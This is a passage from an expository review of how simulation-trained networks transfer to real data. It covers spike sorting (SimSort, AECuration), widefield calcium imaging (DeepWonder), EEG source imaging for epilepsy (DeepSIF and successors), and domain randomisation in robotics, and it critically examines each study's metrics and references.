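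SimSort also tests assignment alone, by clustering the true spikes' waveforms and measuring how well the clusters match the true neurons with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. SimSort's embeddings scored 0.91 without drift and 0.89 with it. Applying UMAP directly to the waveforms, with no trained network, gave 0.88 and 0.85. The trained embedding improves assignment slightly, but on these recordings the detector seems to be the larger improvement over simple methods.

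Detection, assignment and overall accuracy on the hybrid sets also rose almost steadily as the simulated training set grew from 256 recordings to 8,192.

The detector did much worse on the WaveClus data. Zhang and colleagues also tested SimSort after fine-tuning, or further training on data from the target set. On the easy recordings, fine-tuning raised detection precision from 0.59 to 0.98, reducing false events from about 70 to about two for every 100 real spikes detected. Overall sorting accuracy rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. (The 0.70 is below the 0.75 in the main comparison, so the two results probably do not cover the same recordings.)

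A failure this large could leave the final score almost unchanged because the score counts only the best-fitting cluster for each true neuron, so extra clusters of false events do not lower it. Many of the false events probably did form their own clusters. If they had spread evenly over the clusters of the true neurons, no cluster could have had a precision above 0.59. Accuracy cannot exceed precision, yet the average accuracy was 0.70.

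False events are a serious problem for scientists, because in a recording without labels, a cluster of them looks like another neuron until someone examines and rejects it. The final accuracy alone would have suggested that SimSort transferred to the WaveClus data almost as well as it could, although its first stage had failed badly. The same can happen with any system that works in stages, so its developers should report how well each stage transfers.

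The cause is less clear. Augmentation added all the noise in the training data, so the detector may have misclassified background fluctuations in the WaveClus data as spikes. The hybrid recordings did not cause the same problem, even though they were also new to the network.

### How real the test recordings were

Zhang and colleagues accurately describe the hybrid and WaveClus sets as based on real-world data, but in the hybrid recordings, which come from the SpikeForest benchmark, only the spike waveforms are real. The background is artificial noise whose strength falls with frequency, and the drift is artificial too. *HuiduRep* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the drift as a smooth back-and-forth movement with an amplitude of 20 micrometres, completed twice in 20 minutes. These recordings therefore test whether a network trained on simulated waveforms can handle real ones, but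 they hardly test whether it can handle real noise.

Real drift may also be harder to handle. *KIASORT*, which presents a newer sorting program of the same name, reports physical simulations in which probe movements of less than a micrometre distorted each neuron's waveform differently. Standard drift correction cannot undo such distortions.

The WaveClus recordings are semi-artificial too. Each mixes real waveforms from three neurons with background noise on a single channel, and Zhang and colleagues copied that channel to get the four that SimSort needs. Copied channels lack the differences in spike size between contacts that help sorters tell neurons apart. This could partly explain why KiloSort and KiloSort2, which rely on spatial templates, scored only 0.17 and 0.10 on the difficult recordings.

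Two other tests used fully real recordings but had no ground truth. One compared SimSort's embeddings with CEED's on 400 neurons recorded with Neuropixels probes, which have hundreds of contacts. SimSort scored slightly higher, but the labels treated as correct came from another spike-sorting program, so the test measures agreement with that program.

For the other, Zhang and colleagues ran SimSort on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Many neurons there fire most when the animal sees edges at a particular angle, a property called orientation tuning. If a cluster shows a clear preferred angle, its spikes probably come from visual neurons, because random noise would not depend on what the mouse sees. But tuning is a weak check on accuracy. A sorter that missed half of a neuron's spikes at random would still find the same preferred angle, and a cluster that mixed two neurons with similar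 preferences could still look like a single neuron.

### What paired recordings would add

In a paired recording, the noise, the drift, the spike timing and the changes in spike shape during a burst are real. A test on such recordings would show whether SimSort's detector mistakes background activity for spikes, though only for events that end up in the known neuron's cluster. It would also show whether the embedding keeps a neuron's spikes together during a burst. Because only one neuron per recording is labelled, the test could not show how well SimSort separates a whole population.

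Suitable recordings have been public for years. *Unsupervised Sparse Coding-based Spiking Neural Network for Real-time Spike Sorting* (Mélot, Wood and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-power sorter on four of them, each a tetrode recording of about four minutes from the hippocampus of anaesthetised rats. The known neuron's peak ranges from 4.3 to 8.0 times the background noise, and one recording contains natural drift. SimSort could run on these recordings without modification because they have the four contacts it is designed for.

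No such test of SimSort appears to exist yet. The closest to a later independent comparison is Cao and colleagues' study, but they copied SimSort's hybrid scores from its paper instead of running the program. They did run two newer sorters on the same recordings, including Kilosort4, which Zhang and colleagues cite but did not include in their comparison. Kilosort4 scored 0.40 without drift and 0.34 with it, well below SimSort's 0.62 and 0.56. However, Kilosort4's developers built it for probes with hundreds of contacts, so a four-contact test may be a poor guide to its performance in normal use.

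Cao and colleagues' sorter, HuiduRep, scored higher than SimSort, with 0.70 ± 0.02 without drift and 0.60 ± 0.02 with it. It was trained on real spikes from two recordings in the mouse hippocampus. HuiduRep also uses contrastive learning, but its related pairs are two distorted copies of the same spike, so it does not need to know which neuron fired. It still depends on KiloSort2.5 to find good spikes. This result weakens the case that a shortage of labels makes simulation necessary, since real spikes without ground truth may work as well or better for learning what makes two waveforms similar.

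HuiduRep can also pass each new waveform through a network trained to restore distorted spikes, which moves unfamiliar data closer to its training data. This raised accuracy on the recordings with drift from 0.56 to 0.60, but lowered the adjusted Rand index from 0.72 to 0.44 on recordings that already resembled the training data. The step is therefore worth using only when the new data don't resemble the training data.

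Cao and colleagues then tested HuiduRep on nine paired recordings from isolated retina. HuiduRep had scored 0.10 higher than the original KiloSort on the hybrid recordings without drift, but here both scored 0.80, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.09. This does not prove that the hybrid lead was an artefact, because the retinal tissue and 64-contact array differ from the hybrid set. But since a lead of 0.10 can disappear on paired recordings, SimSort's lead of 0.02 is no basis for expecting it to score higher on them. SimSort could not be tested on these recordings because its networks accept only four contacts. Its software page still lists tetrodes as the only supported electrodes and announces a version for Neuropixels probes.

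### AECuration: removing false spikes

AECuration only checks events that another program has already detected or sorted, and discards those that do not look like spikes. Li and colleagues trained it on 8,329 spikes from the simulator MEArec. The network is an autoencoder. It compresses a 3-millisecond waveform from 90 voltage values to eight numbers, then reconstructs the waveform from those eight. Because it was trained only on spikes, it should reconstruct spikes well and other events badly. The program rejects an event if the reconstruction error is above a threshold, normally 1.5.

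On new simulated data, AECuration distinguished spikes from other events with 97.46% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test. Some of the non-spikes were sine, sawtooth and square waves with added noise, and the others were simulated spikes with three times as much noise as the training data. Muscle activity or a sudden movement can produce far more varied shapes.

Unlike SimSort's developers, Li and colleagues tested on paired recordings, from four public collections covering rat hippocampus, rat and mouse cortex, and mouse retina. They were able to use the same trained network throughout, on probes with 4 to 64 contacts, because the autoencoder processes one contact at a time and so does not depend on the probe's layout.

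Li and colleagues report that AECuration raised the "sensitivity" of existing sorters by up to 20%. They define sensitivity as the share of a cluster's events that match true spikes, which is precision, although many readers will take it to mean recall. A filter that only deletes events can raise precision just by being strict, and this measure does not count the true spikes it deletes. The 20% is the largest gain across several sorters, datasets and threshold settings. On the retinal recordings, precision was already high and hardly changed.

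Li and colleagues also applied AECuration to their own recording from mouse hippocampus, which has no ground truth. Because a neuron cannot fire twice within about 1.5 milliseconds, they accepted a cluster if fewer than 5% of the intervals between its spikes were shorter than that. Filtering the events before clustering raised the accepted share from 55.3% to 85.5%.

Most of this increase comes from having fewer bad clusters. Without the filter, 57 of 103 clusters passed, and with it 59 of 69 did, so AECuration added only two acceptable clusters but cut the bad ones from 46 to 10. Deleting the same number of events at random left 30 bad clusters and 50 good ones, so the filter did more than thin the data. Its main benefit is to save people the work of rejecting bad clusters by hand, and it reveals few neurons that a sorter would otherwise miss.

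### DeepWonder: finding neurons in images

Microscopes can also record neurons' activity through calcium imaging, in which neurons contain a fluorescent molecule that brightens when they fire. A widefield microscope films thousands of neurons at once, but it lights up the whole depth of the tissue, so blurred light from cells above and below the focal plane hides the ones in focus. A two-photon microscope avoids most of this blur by scanning one small spot at a time, which makes it much slower over large areas.

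*Rapid detection of neurons in widefield calcium imaging datasets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from SimSort's) describes DeepWonder, a system trained to remove the blur. Its simulator models blood vessels, neurons, the fine branches between them and the optics of the particular microscope. It produces each film twice, once with the background and once without. One network learns from these pairs to remove the background, and a second then picks out the individual neurons. The pairs have to be simulated because a real widefield microscope cannot film the same tissue without its background.

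To test the result on real brains, the team built a microscope that switched rapidly between the two methods, and filmed the same neurons 15 times a second with each. The two-photon film served as ground truth. It measures the same fluorescence more cleanly but does not record spikes directly, so it cannot reveal errors that both methods share.

In one example, DeepWonder found 47 neurons, of which 44 matched active neurons in the two-photon film. Across 20 recordings from five mice, its average F1 score was 0.88 ± 0.03 (standard deviation), compared with 0.90 ± 0.03 on simulated recordings. The conventional program CNMF-E scored 0.81 on the simulated recordings and 0.73 on the real ones, so DeepWonder's lead was larger on the real recordings.

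DeepWonder was less successful at recovering how each neuron's brightness changed over time. In simulation, the correlation between its output and the true signal averaged 0.96, compared with 0.79 for CNMF-E. On real recordings, the median correlation with the two-photon signal was 0.84 for DeepWonder and 0.79 for CNMF-E. Noise in the two-photon signal probably accounts for some of DeepWonder's drop, since even a perfect reconstruction would not match it exactly. But that noise affects both programs, and DeepWonder lost most of the advantage it had in simulation. A scientist could therefore use the simulated scores to predict how many neurons DeepWonder will find, but not how accurately it will trace their activity.

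DeepWonder has stronger evidence of transfer than SimSort, mainly because its developers had a reference for whole populations of neurons in living animals. Its simulator may also have made transfer easier, because it reproduces the background that the network has to remove and is matched to one microscope, whereas SimSort's simulator leaves out recording noise. The two tasks differ too much for this comparison to show how much the simulated background matters.

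## Locating brain sources from scalp EEG

Spike sorting distinguishes neurons using an electrode placed among them. An EEG electrode instead sits on the scalp, separated from the brain by skin, bone and fluid, and picks up a mixture of activity from the whole cortex. Source imaging estimates which regions produced that mixture. It could be valuable before epilepsy surgery, because the usual way to find where seizures start is to implant electrodes in the brain and wait, often for several days, for seizures to occur.

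### Many source patterns, one scalp signal

Source imaging has to solve the forward model $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{S} + \mathbf{N}$ for the source activity $\mathbf{S}$, given the electrode voltages $\mathbf{M}$. This is the EEG inverse problem. DeepSIF uses 76 electrodes and 994 cortical regions, which gives 76 equations for 994 unknowns at each moment. At least 918 independent patterns of activity therefore produce no voltage at any electrode. Adding any amount of them to a solution gives another solution that fits the recording equally well, so even a noise-free recording cannot determine the source activity on its own. Every method has to assume something about which patterns are likely.

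In conventional methods, the assumption is an explicit formula. The minimum-norm estimate is the pattern with the least total energy that still fits the data. This favours shallow sources, which need less current to produce a given voltage on the scalp. The widely used sLORETA method corrects for this by dividing the estimate at each location by its expected variability. According to Phillips and colleagues, sLORETA locates a single source without bias if the head and noise models are correct. This guarantee does not extend to several sources at once, and sLORETA maps tend to make sources look larger than they are.

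### How a network takes its assumptions from the simulator

A network trained on simulations has no such formula, but it still makes an assumption. Suppose there is one sensor and there are two sources, a shallow one of strength $s_1$ and a deep one of strength $s_2$, whose signal reaches the sensor at half the strength:

$$m = s_1 + 0.5\,s_2.$$

If the sensor reads 10, the sources could be (10, 0), (0, 20), (8, 4) or any other pair on the same line. A network trained to minimise mean squared error learns to output the average of the source strengths that produced this reading in the simulations. If the simulator draws the two strengths independently from normal distributions with mean zero and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, that average is

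$$\hat s_1 = \frac{v_1\,m}{v_1 + 0.25\,v_2}, \qquad \hat s_2 = \frac{0.5\,v_2\,m}{v_1 + 0.25\,v_2}.$$

With equal variances, the network's answer is (8, 4), which is also the minimum-norm estimate. If the simulator makes the deep source typically twice as strong, so that $v_2 = 4v_1$, the answer becomes (5, 10). If the simulator only ever activates the deep source, it becomes (0, 20). All three answers reproduce the reading exactly, and each is the best possible answer for cases from its own simulator. Testing on held-out simulations would therefore not reveal that an assumption was wrong.

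Averaging can also produce answers that are impossible in the simulator. Suppose only one source is active at a time, and a reading of 10 is equally likely to come from the first source at strength 10 or the second at strength 20. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 20) is (5, 10), which has both sources active.

*Decoupling Time and Space* (Morik, Palarus and colleagues, 2026) argues that full-sized networks also get their assumptions from the process that generates the synthetic data. The paper's simulator activates 1 to 20 patches of the brain, which stay in place throughout each example. DeepSIF is trained only on single-patch examples, so its training data include no seizures that start in two places.

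### DeepSIF from simulated seizures to patients

To train DeepSIF for seizures, Sun, Sohrabpour and colleagues sorted the output of their neural mass model into types of activity and discarded the normal type. For each of the other five types, which range from isolated spikes to smooth rhythms, they kept 10,000 parameter settings and reserved a fifth for testing. To make each example, they chose a cortical region at random, added neighbouring regions to form a patch, and assigned it a seizure waveform. In some examples, the centre and edge of the patch had different waveforms, to imitate activity that changes as it spreads. After applying the head model and adding noise, they had about 1.24 million pairs of scalp signals and source activity.

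The network has two parts. One combines the signals from all electrodes at each moment, and the other, a recurrent network, uses earlier moments to interpret later ones. Together they estimate the activity of all 994 regions over time.

For each patient, Sun and colleagues removed artefacts from the first three seconds of a seizure recording and gave the result to the trained network. They identified the seizure's main frequency by hand, kept only the part of the output near that frequency, and added up the energy in each region. An automatic threshold then divided the regions into active and inactive. The researchers did not train the network on any patient's data, so the transfer was zero-shot, although people still had to prepare the recordings.

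The study included 33 patients who later had surgery, but some lacked scans needed for some of the comparisons. Sensitivity, or recall, is here roughly the share of the reference region that the estimate covers, and specificity is the share of the remaining cortex that it correctly leaves inactive. The study uses modified versions of both.

| Measure | Held-out simulation | Patients | Reference in patients |
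|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.87 ± 0.14 | 0.44 ± 0.24 | Tissue removed by the surgeon, 27 patients |
| Specificity | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | Tissue removed by the surgeon, 27 patients |
| Localisation error | 1.34 ± 1.28 mm | 16.94 ± 9.08 mm | Implanted electrodes, 16 patients |
| Waveform correlation | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | Strongest scalp channel, 33 patients |

The simulated test was easy in that the same head model generated the training and test data, and the true source always consisted of regions the network could choose from. These regions are roughly a centimetre across, so an average error of 1.34 mm means the network usually picked exactly the right ones. Phillips and colleagues warn that testing on synthetic data can "greatly inflate" accuracy. Even in simulation, the average error rose to 8.7 mm in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which is deeper and harder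 to image.

For the waveform correlations in the table, Sun and colleagues compared the network's output with the true source in simulation, but with a scalp channel in patients. That channel is part of the network's input, so the patient correlation of 0.81 shows that the output follows the recorded rhythm but is not evidence that the rhythm came from the estimated location.

### Two distances to the seizure onset zone

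The seizure onset zone is the area where implanted electrodes pick up the start of a seizure. The study reports the distance to this zone as 10.89 mm in its abstract but 16.94 mm in its comparison with other methods.

Sun and colleagues calculated the smaller figure by averaging the distance from each electrode in the zone to the nearest region in the estimate. This measures distance in one direction only, so an estimate that covered the whole cortex would do very well, because some part of it would be close to every electrode.

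The larger figure, 16.94 mm, averages that distance with the reverse distance, from each estimated region to the nearest electrode in the zone. If both figures cover the same 16 patients, the reverse distance is about $2 \times 16.94 - 10.89 \approx 23$ mm. The estimates therefore came fairly close to most of the electrodes but also included regions much further away. The simulated error of 1.34 mm should be compared with the 16.94 mm figure, because both average the two directions.

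sLORETA's error on this two-way measure was 21.28 mm, about 4 mm more than DeepSIF's, a statistically significant difference. Compared with the removed tissue, sLORETA's estimates had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.42, almost the reverse of DeepSIF's scores. The geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is high only when both are high, was 0.62 ± 0.22 for DeepSIF and 0.60 ± 0.15 for sLORETA.

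The two methods are practically equal by that combined score, but they make opposite errors. DeepSIF marks a small area that lies mostly inside the removed tissue but misses much of that tissue. sLORETA covers nearly all of the removed tissue along with a large part of the healthy brain, so its map would be of little use to a surgeon. The scores also depend on the automatic threshold. A stricter threshold would make sLORETA's maps smaller, raising its specificity and lowering its sensitivity, so results at one threshold cannot show which method provides more information about the source.

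### How much of the drop comes from the reference

Sensitivity fell from 0.87 in simulation to 0.44 in patients, but the reference also changed, from the source itself to the tissue the surgeon removed, which usually includes more than the source. Sun and colleagues point out that the extent of an operation also depends on the patient's goals, the anatomy the surgeon encounters and the risks of cutting further, so the removed region is not necessarily the ground truth.

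Suppose DeepSIF found 87% of each patient's true source, as in simulation, and the surgeon removed the whole source plus an equal amount of other tissue. Sensitivity against the removed tissue would then be $0.87/2 \approx 0.44$, the figure in the study. Using the removed tissue as the reference could therefore account for the whole drop, but we don't know whether it does because nobody measured how much of that tissue was generating seizures.

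The same reference makes specificity look better, because any estimate inside the removed tissue counts as correct, even if it is a few centimetres from the true source.

Surgery can also miss the source. DeepSIF's sensitivity was 0.53 among the 18 patients whose seizures stopped and 0.28 among the nine whose seizures continued. A worse reference in the second group would explain this difference, but those patients may also have had seizures that were harder to locate. Even when seizures stop, the outcome shows only that the surgeon removed enough of the source, not how much healthy tissue they also removed.

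Implanted electrodes have a different weakness, because they record only where clinicians chose to place them. A source between two contacts is some distance from both, so even a perfect estimate of its location would be scored as having some error. If no contact is near the true source, the recorded onset zone may be a place the seizure reached later.

A successor to DeepSIF provides some evidence about how much the network contributes to the drop. In *Transformer-based EEG source imaging localizes pathological high-frequency oscillations in focal epilepsy*, Rong, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulations of very fast, brief oscillations that often accompany epileptic spikes. They tested it on 70 such events from 20 patients who were all seizure-free for at least a year after surgery. The network's precision, the share of its estimated regions that lay inside the reference,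 averaged 0.60 for single simulated sources and had a median of 0.34 in patients.

Many of the regions the network identified outside the removed tissue were probably errors, though some may have been real oscillations in tissue that did not need to be removed. Surgery did not miss the source in these patients, since their seizures stopped. Removing extra tissue can only raise precision, so it cannot explain the drop.

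The new network still outperformed sLORETA on the same events, with a median localisation error of 10.9 mm against 20.1 mm and a median precision of 0.34 against 0.11. In simulations with single sources, the network's median error rose from 2.1 mm at the lowest noise level to 8.5 mm at the highest, which is not far from the clinical 10.9 mm. The size of a sim-to-real gap therefore depends partly on which simulated conditions are averaged.

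The error also depends on which real events the researchers select. The 70 events all coincided with spikes, and Rong and colleagues filtered the recordings to emphasise activity linked to those spikes. The network's median error was 47.0 mm across all 880 fast oscillations that their detector found. They attribute this error to oscillations that arise outside the epileptic tissue. Undetected noise could have the same effect, because the network produces a map for any input.

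Electrical stimulation provides a cleaner reference because clinicians know the position of the implanted contact that delivers the pulse. They record the scalp EEG at the same time. *FAIR-ESI* (2026) uses Localize-MI, an open dataset of 61 such sessions from 7 patients. *CANDLE* (2026), which describes another source-imaging network, also includes a test on stimulation sites. These tests can reveal errors in the head model or the estimated location without relying on a surgeon's decisions. But they are a weak check on whether the simulated seizures were realistic, because a pulse at a single point does not resemble a seizure.

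### Testing a network on a second simulator

Another way to get a reliable reference is to test the network on data from a different simulator. *Comprehensive analysis of supervised learning methods for electrical source imaging* (Reynaud, Merlini et al., 2024) did this with two simulators. SEREEGA, a toolbox for simulating EEG, gave each source a smooth, bell-shaped waveform. The other used a neural mass model to produce spikes on top of continuing background activity. Each simulator supplied 10,000 examples with two active patches.

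On each dataset, Reynaud and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a small recurrent network (LSTM) and a network with DeepSIF's design. The table shows the average distance, in millimetres, between the strongest true region and the strongest estimated one.

| Trained on | Tested on | Convolutional | LSTM | DeepSIF design | sLORETA (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEREEGA | SEREEGA | 2.99 | 5.17 | 2.64 | 9.17 |
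| Neural mass | SEREEGA | 11.35 | 12.41 | 11.36 | 9.17 |
| Neural mass | Neural mass | 11.30 | 10.07 | 10.80 | 12.12 |
| SEREEGA | Neural mass | 7.38 | 9.39 | 11.86 | 12.12 |

On SEREEGA test data, all three networks easily beat sLORETA if they had trained on SEREEGA data, but lost to it if they had trained on the neural mass data. That change in training data more than quadrupled the error of the network with the DeepSIF design. This network trained on 8,000 examples instead of 1.24 million, so it is not a fair measure of the published DeepSIF, but the comparison shows how much a good score on simulated data can depend on training data that matches the test data.

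In the opposite direction, from SEREEGA to neural mass data, the networks kept their lead in locating sources. The convolutional network located neural mass sources more accurately after training on SEREEGA (7.38 mm error) than after training on neural mass data (11.30 mm), even though the neural mass simulator is more biologically detailed. The background activity in the neural mass examples may have made it harder to learn where signals come from, though Reynaud and colleagues did not test this. The networks trained on SEREEGA did worse at recovering the extent of the neural mass sources, and all three scored slightly below sLORETA on this measure.

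Testing a network on data from a second simulator can show that it depends on peculiarities of its training data, and because the true sources are known in the second simulator too, researchers can see what kind of errors the network makes. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the network tolerates the differences between those two simulators and can't reveal errors that they share. Reynaud and colleagues used the same head model in both, so a wrong skull conductivity would have affected training and testing equally and left the scores unchanged. Failing the test is not conclusive either, since the second simulator may be less realistic than the first.

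In *Majorization-Minimization Networks for Inverse Problems*, Tran, Reynaud and colleagues (2026) test a newer method with the same pair of simulators and call the result zero-shot transfer, although they use no real data. Morik and colleagues instead varied the head, the part of the simulator that Reynaud and colleagues held fixed. They tested networks on heads that were absent from training and, for one group of heads, almost doubled the skull's conductivity in the test data.

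Reynaud and colleagues also took networks trained on SEREEGA simulations and tested them on one person's real EEG responses to images shown on one side of the visual field. The early response should come from the visual cortex on the opposite side. The maps from sLORETA and the minimum-norm estimate were spread out but strongest in roughly the right area. The networks' maps were more compact, but their peaks lay just outside that area.

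As a further check, the researchers calculated what scalp signal each estimated source would produce and compared it with the recording. The convolutional network and the DeepSIF design matched the recording better than the LSTM did. A poor match would reveal a bad estimate, but a good match is limited evidence of the right location because different sources can produce the same scalp signal, just as (8, 4) and (0, 20) both give a reading of 10.

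### The state of the field in 2026

In their 2026 review, Phillips and colleagues list simulated localisation errors of 4.22 mm for an early recurrent network, 11.05 mm for a convolutional one called ConvDip and 1.56 mm for an earlier version of DeepSIF. Each team tested on its own simulations, so these figures do not show which method is best. Even within a single study, the method that does better in simulation may not do better on real recordings. In *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026), the more complex of two related networks did best in simulation, but the simpler one gave sharper results on noisy single trials from real people. The real recordings had no ground truth, so the comparison was based on how focused and biologically plausible the maps looked.

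The review's clinical figures also vary widely. The earlier DeepSIF had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.49 when measured against the removed tissue. A different network, also trained on simulations, had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.81 on a public set of seizure recordings. Its higher recall is some evidence that not all of DeepSIF's misses came from using removed tissue as the reference. But the patients and operations differed, and the second group's surgeons may have removed less of the healthy tissue.

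Conventional source imaging is already available in commercial software, some of it cleared for clinical use. Phillips and colleagues cite an independent study of two such packages, CURRY and BESA. The packages performed similarly in matching clinicians' judgement of where spikes between seizures arise, but neither reliably identified the tissue responsible for the seizures.

Some teams train networks on scalp and intracranial EEG recorded at the same time instead of on simulations. Hospitals often collect these recordings from epilepsy patients before surgery. The networks learn from real heads and real noise, but only for the places where a patient has implanted electrodes. Simulations cover the whole cortex, so the two kinds of data could complement each other, but Phillips and colleagues knew of no method trained on both. For the next five years, they recommend large standardised datasets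 and shared benchmarks that require uncertainty estimates. They expect source imaging to take more than ten years to become a routine clinical standard.

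## Training across many randomised simulators

In Reynaud and colleagues' tests, source-imaging networks that outperformed sLORETA on data from their training simulator could do worse than sLORETA on data from another simulator. Roboticists face the same problem when they move a policy from a simulator to a real machine. Their usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one set. *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, describes the method as standard for walking and whole-body control.

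### The algorithm and its objective

The developer first builds a simulator that roughly matches the real system, chooses which parameters to vary, and gives each one a range. Let $\xi$ be one complete set of parameter values and $p(\xi)$ the distribution that supplies them, often a uniform one over each range. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw $\xi$ from $p(\xi)$ and set up the simulator with those values.
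2. Run the policy for one episode, a single attempt at the task from start to finish.
3. Update the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return over the whole distribution,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\xi\Big]\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The inner average covers chance events within one simulated world, and the outer average covers the different worlds. The real world does not appear in the formula. A setting that happens to match reality counts only as much as its probability under $p(\xi)$.

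Developers run many episodes at once. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes training with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. But training still covers only a sample of the possible settings, and a policy tends to score better on that sample than on new draws. Muratore, Gienger and Peters call this simulation optimisation bias in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They also derive an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one, and show that the bound shrinks with more sampled simulators. Testing on newly drawn settings can reveal the bias, but this is still a test in simulation.

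Randomising appearance has a different purpose from randomising physics. Colours, textures and lighting change what a camera records but not what the robot's actions do. The right way to grasp a cup is the same on a red table as on a blue one, so a good policy learns to ignore the table's colour. Friction, mass and motor delay change the result of each action. A policy that ignores them is limited to actions that work tolerably in every simulated world, while a better one infers the physics of its current world and adjusts. Researchers can randomise simulated neural circuits similarly by varying the properties of the cells and their inputs.

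### From noisy simulations to robot hands

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, some roboticists designed controllers by artificial evolution, in which a program keeps and recombines the small neural networks that score best at a task. This was slow on real hardware, where one team needed 65 hours to evolve a controller that steered a small robot without collisions.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They measured the noise in the sensors and motors of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount, or twice that amount. They did five runs for each of two tasks at each noise level, which produced 30 controllers. They rated out of ten how closely each controller's behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour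 in simulation.

| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Driving towards a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with the measured amount of noise did best on both tasks, though the ratings were subjective and each average covers only five controllers. Individual failures show why. In simulation, one controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path and hit objects on its blind side. Another controller, evolved with double noise, used two light sensors that were both barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In simulation, random noise occasionally pushed both signals high enough to drive the robot forward. The real robot had too little noise for this and mostly jittered from side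 to side.

The second failure shows that adding more noise is not enough to make a controller robust, because controllers can exploit noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator's properties, including its noise level, should change from one trial to the next. In his method, the developer first lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires. The developer models these approximately and varies them slightly between trials, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model. Everything else in the simulator varies so much that no controller can score reliably by depending on it.

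This allowed Jakobi to use very crude simulators. In one task, a Khepera robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the next junction. The simulator consisted of two tables, with 72 and 80 values, and about 300 lines of code. It treated the maze walls as an endless corridor wherever the robot's short-range sensors could not detect the difference. For a second robot, Jakobi evolved controllers that used a camera to distinguish a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. In both cases, he reports, controllers that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust in reality.

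Jakobi hypothesised that with enough variation of the right kind, it does not matter how inaccurate a simulator is. More variation makes training harder, though, and he acknowledged that beyond some level no reliable controller will evolve. His two tasks also needed only a few simple interactions, which a developer could list in advance. Such a list is much harder to make for a hand manipulating an object.

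Deep learning made it possible to train on far more variation. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a vision-based controller for a quadcopter entirely on artificial images with highly randomised rendering. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues did the same for locating objects on a table. Their network only interpreted images, so their result shows the effect of appearance separately from that of physics. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation to turn an object to a requested orientation, varying friction and other physical parameters as well as the object's appearance. Policies trained without randomisation did far worse on the real hand.

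In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube and let a program choose how widely each simulator parameter varied. Training started from a single setting, and the program widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well enough at its edge. The variation therefore became harder only as the policy improved, and the developers no longer had to guess each final range. Because the program relied on performance in simulation, it could not add a range for a parameter the simulator lacked.

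### Humanoid robots in 2026

The method now works for machines that are much harder to control than a Khepera. *AdaptManip* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that lifts and delivers boxes. During training, the developers varied the robot's mass, floor friction, the strength of the motor response and outside disturbances, along with the box's size, mass, centre of mass and surface properties. They trained one policy for walking and another for handling the box, each for about a day on one graphics card. After checking the result in a second simulator, they loaded it onto the robot without further tuning. *ZEST* (2026) reports zero-shot transfer for athletic movements after training with noisy observations, random pushes, varied friction and slightly varied masses.

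Developers also often randomise delays. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, uses delays of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds between a command and its execution. It draws most parameters at the start of each episode, as Jakobi recommended, and draws them independently of one another. Independent draws are convenient, but they can produce unlikely combinations and give too little weight to likely ones. For instance, if a heavier robot usually has more joint friction, independent draws ignore this.

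These policies do not train on the real robot, but the developers' experience with it can still influence the ranges. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that the ankles of one humanoid, Atlas R1, had high stiction, the friction a joint must overcome before it starts to move. The developers therefore also randomised joint friction for that robot. A team that had never worked with Atlas R1 might have left it out, so the transfer is partly due to the developers' knowledge of the hardware.

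### Why a policy needs memory

Suppose a robot has one control and should move right at each of 100 steps. The control works as commanded in half of the simulated worlds and in reverse in the other half. The robot's observations show which kind of world it is in only through the effect of its latest push.

A memoryless policy cannot use what happened after earlier pushes. If it commands "right" with probability $q$ at each step, it makes $100q$ correct moves on average when the control works normally and $100(1-q)$ when it is reversed. The average over the two worlds is 50 whatever $q$ is, so more training cannot improve it.

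A policy with memory can command "right" once and use the result to choose its later commands. If the robot moves right, the policy repeats the command, and otherwise it commands "left" from then on. It makes 100 correct moves in the normal world and 99 in the reversed one, an average of 99.5. The test wastes at most one step, however long the episode is.

If the real control is dead, both policies score zero, because training covered only the normal and reversed cases. If the robot also had a working spare control that was never needed in training, the best possible policy would switch to it and score almost 100, but the trained policy has had no reason to learn to do so. Memory lets a policy choose only among responses it practised in the simulator.

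Real policies learn such tests without anyone programming them. Some use a recurrent network, as OpenAI's hand did, while others receive a short history of observations at every step. The walking robot in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* cannot measure its forward speed directly, so its developers set that input to zero and rely on the observation history instead.

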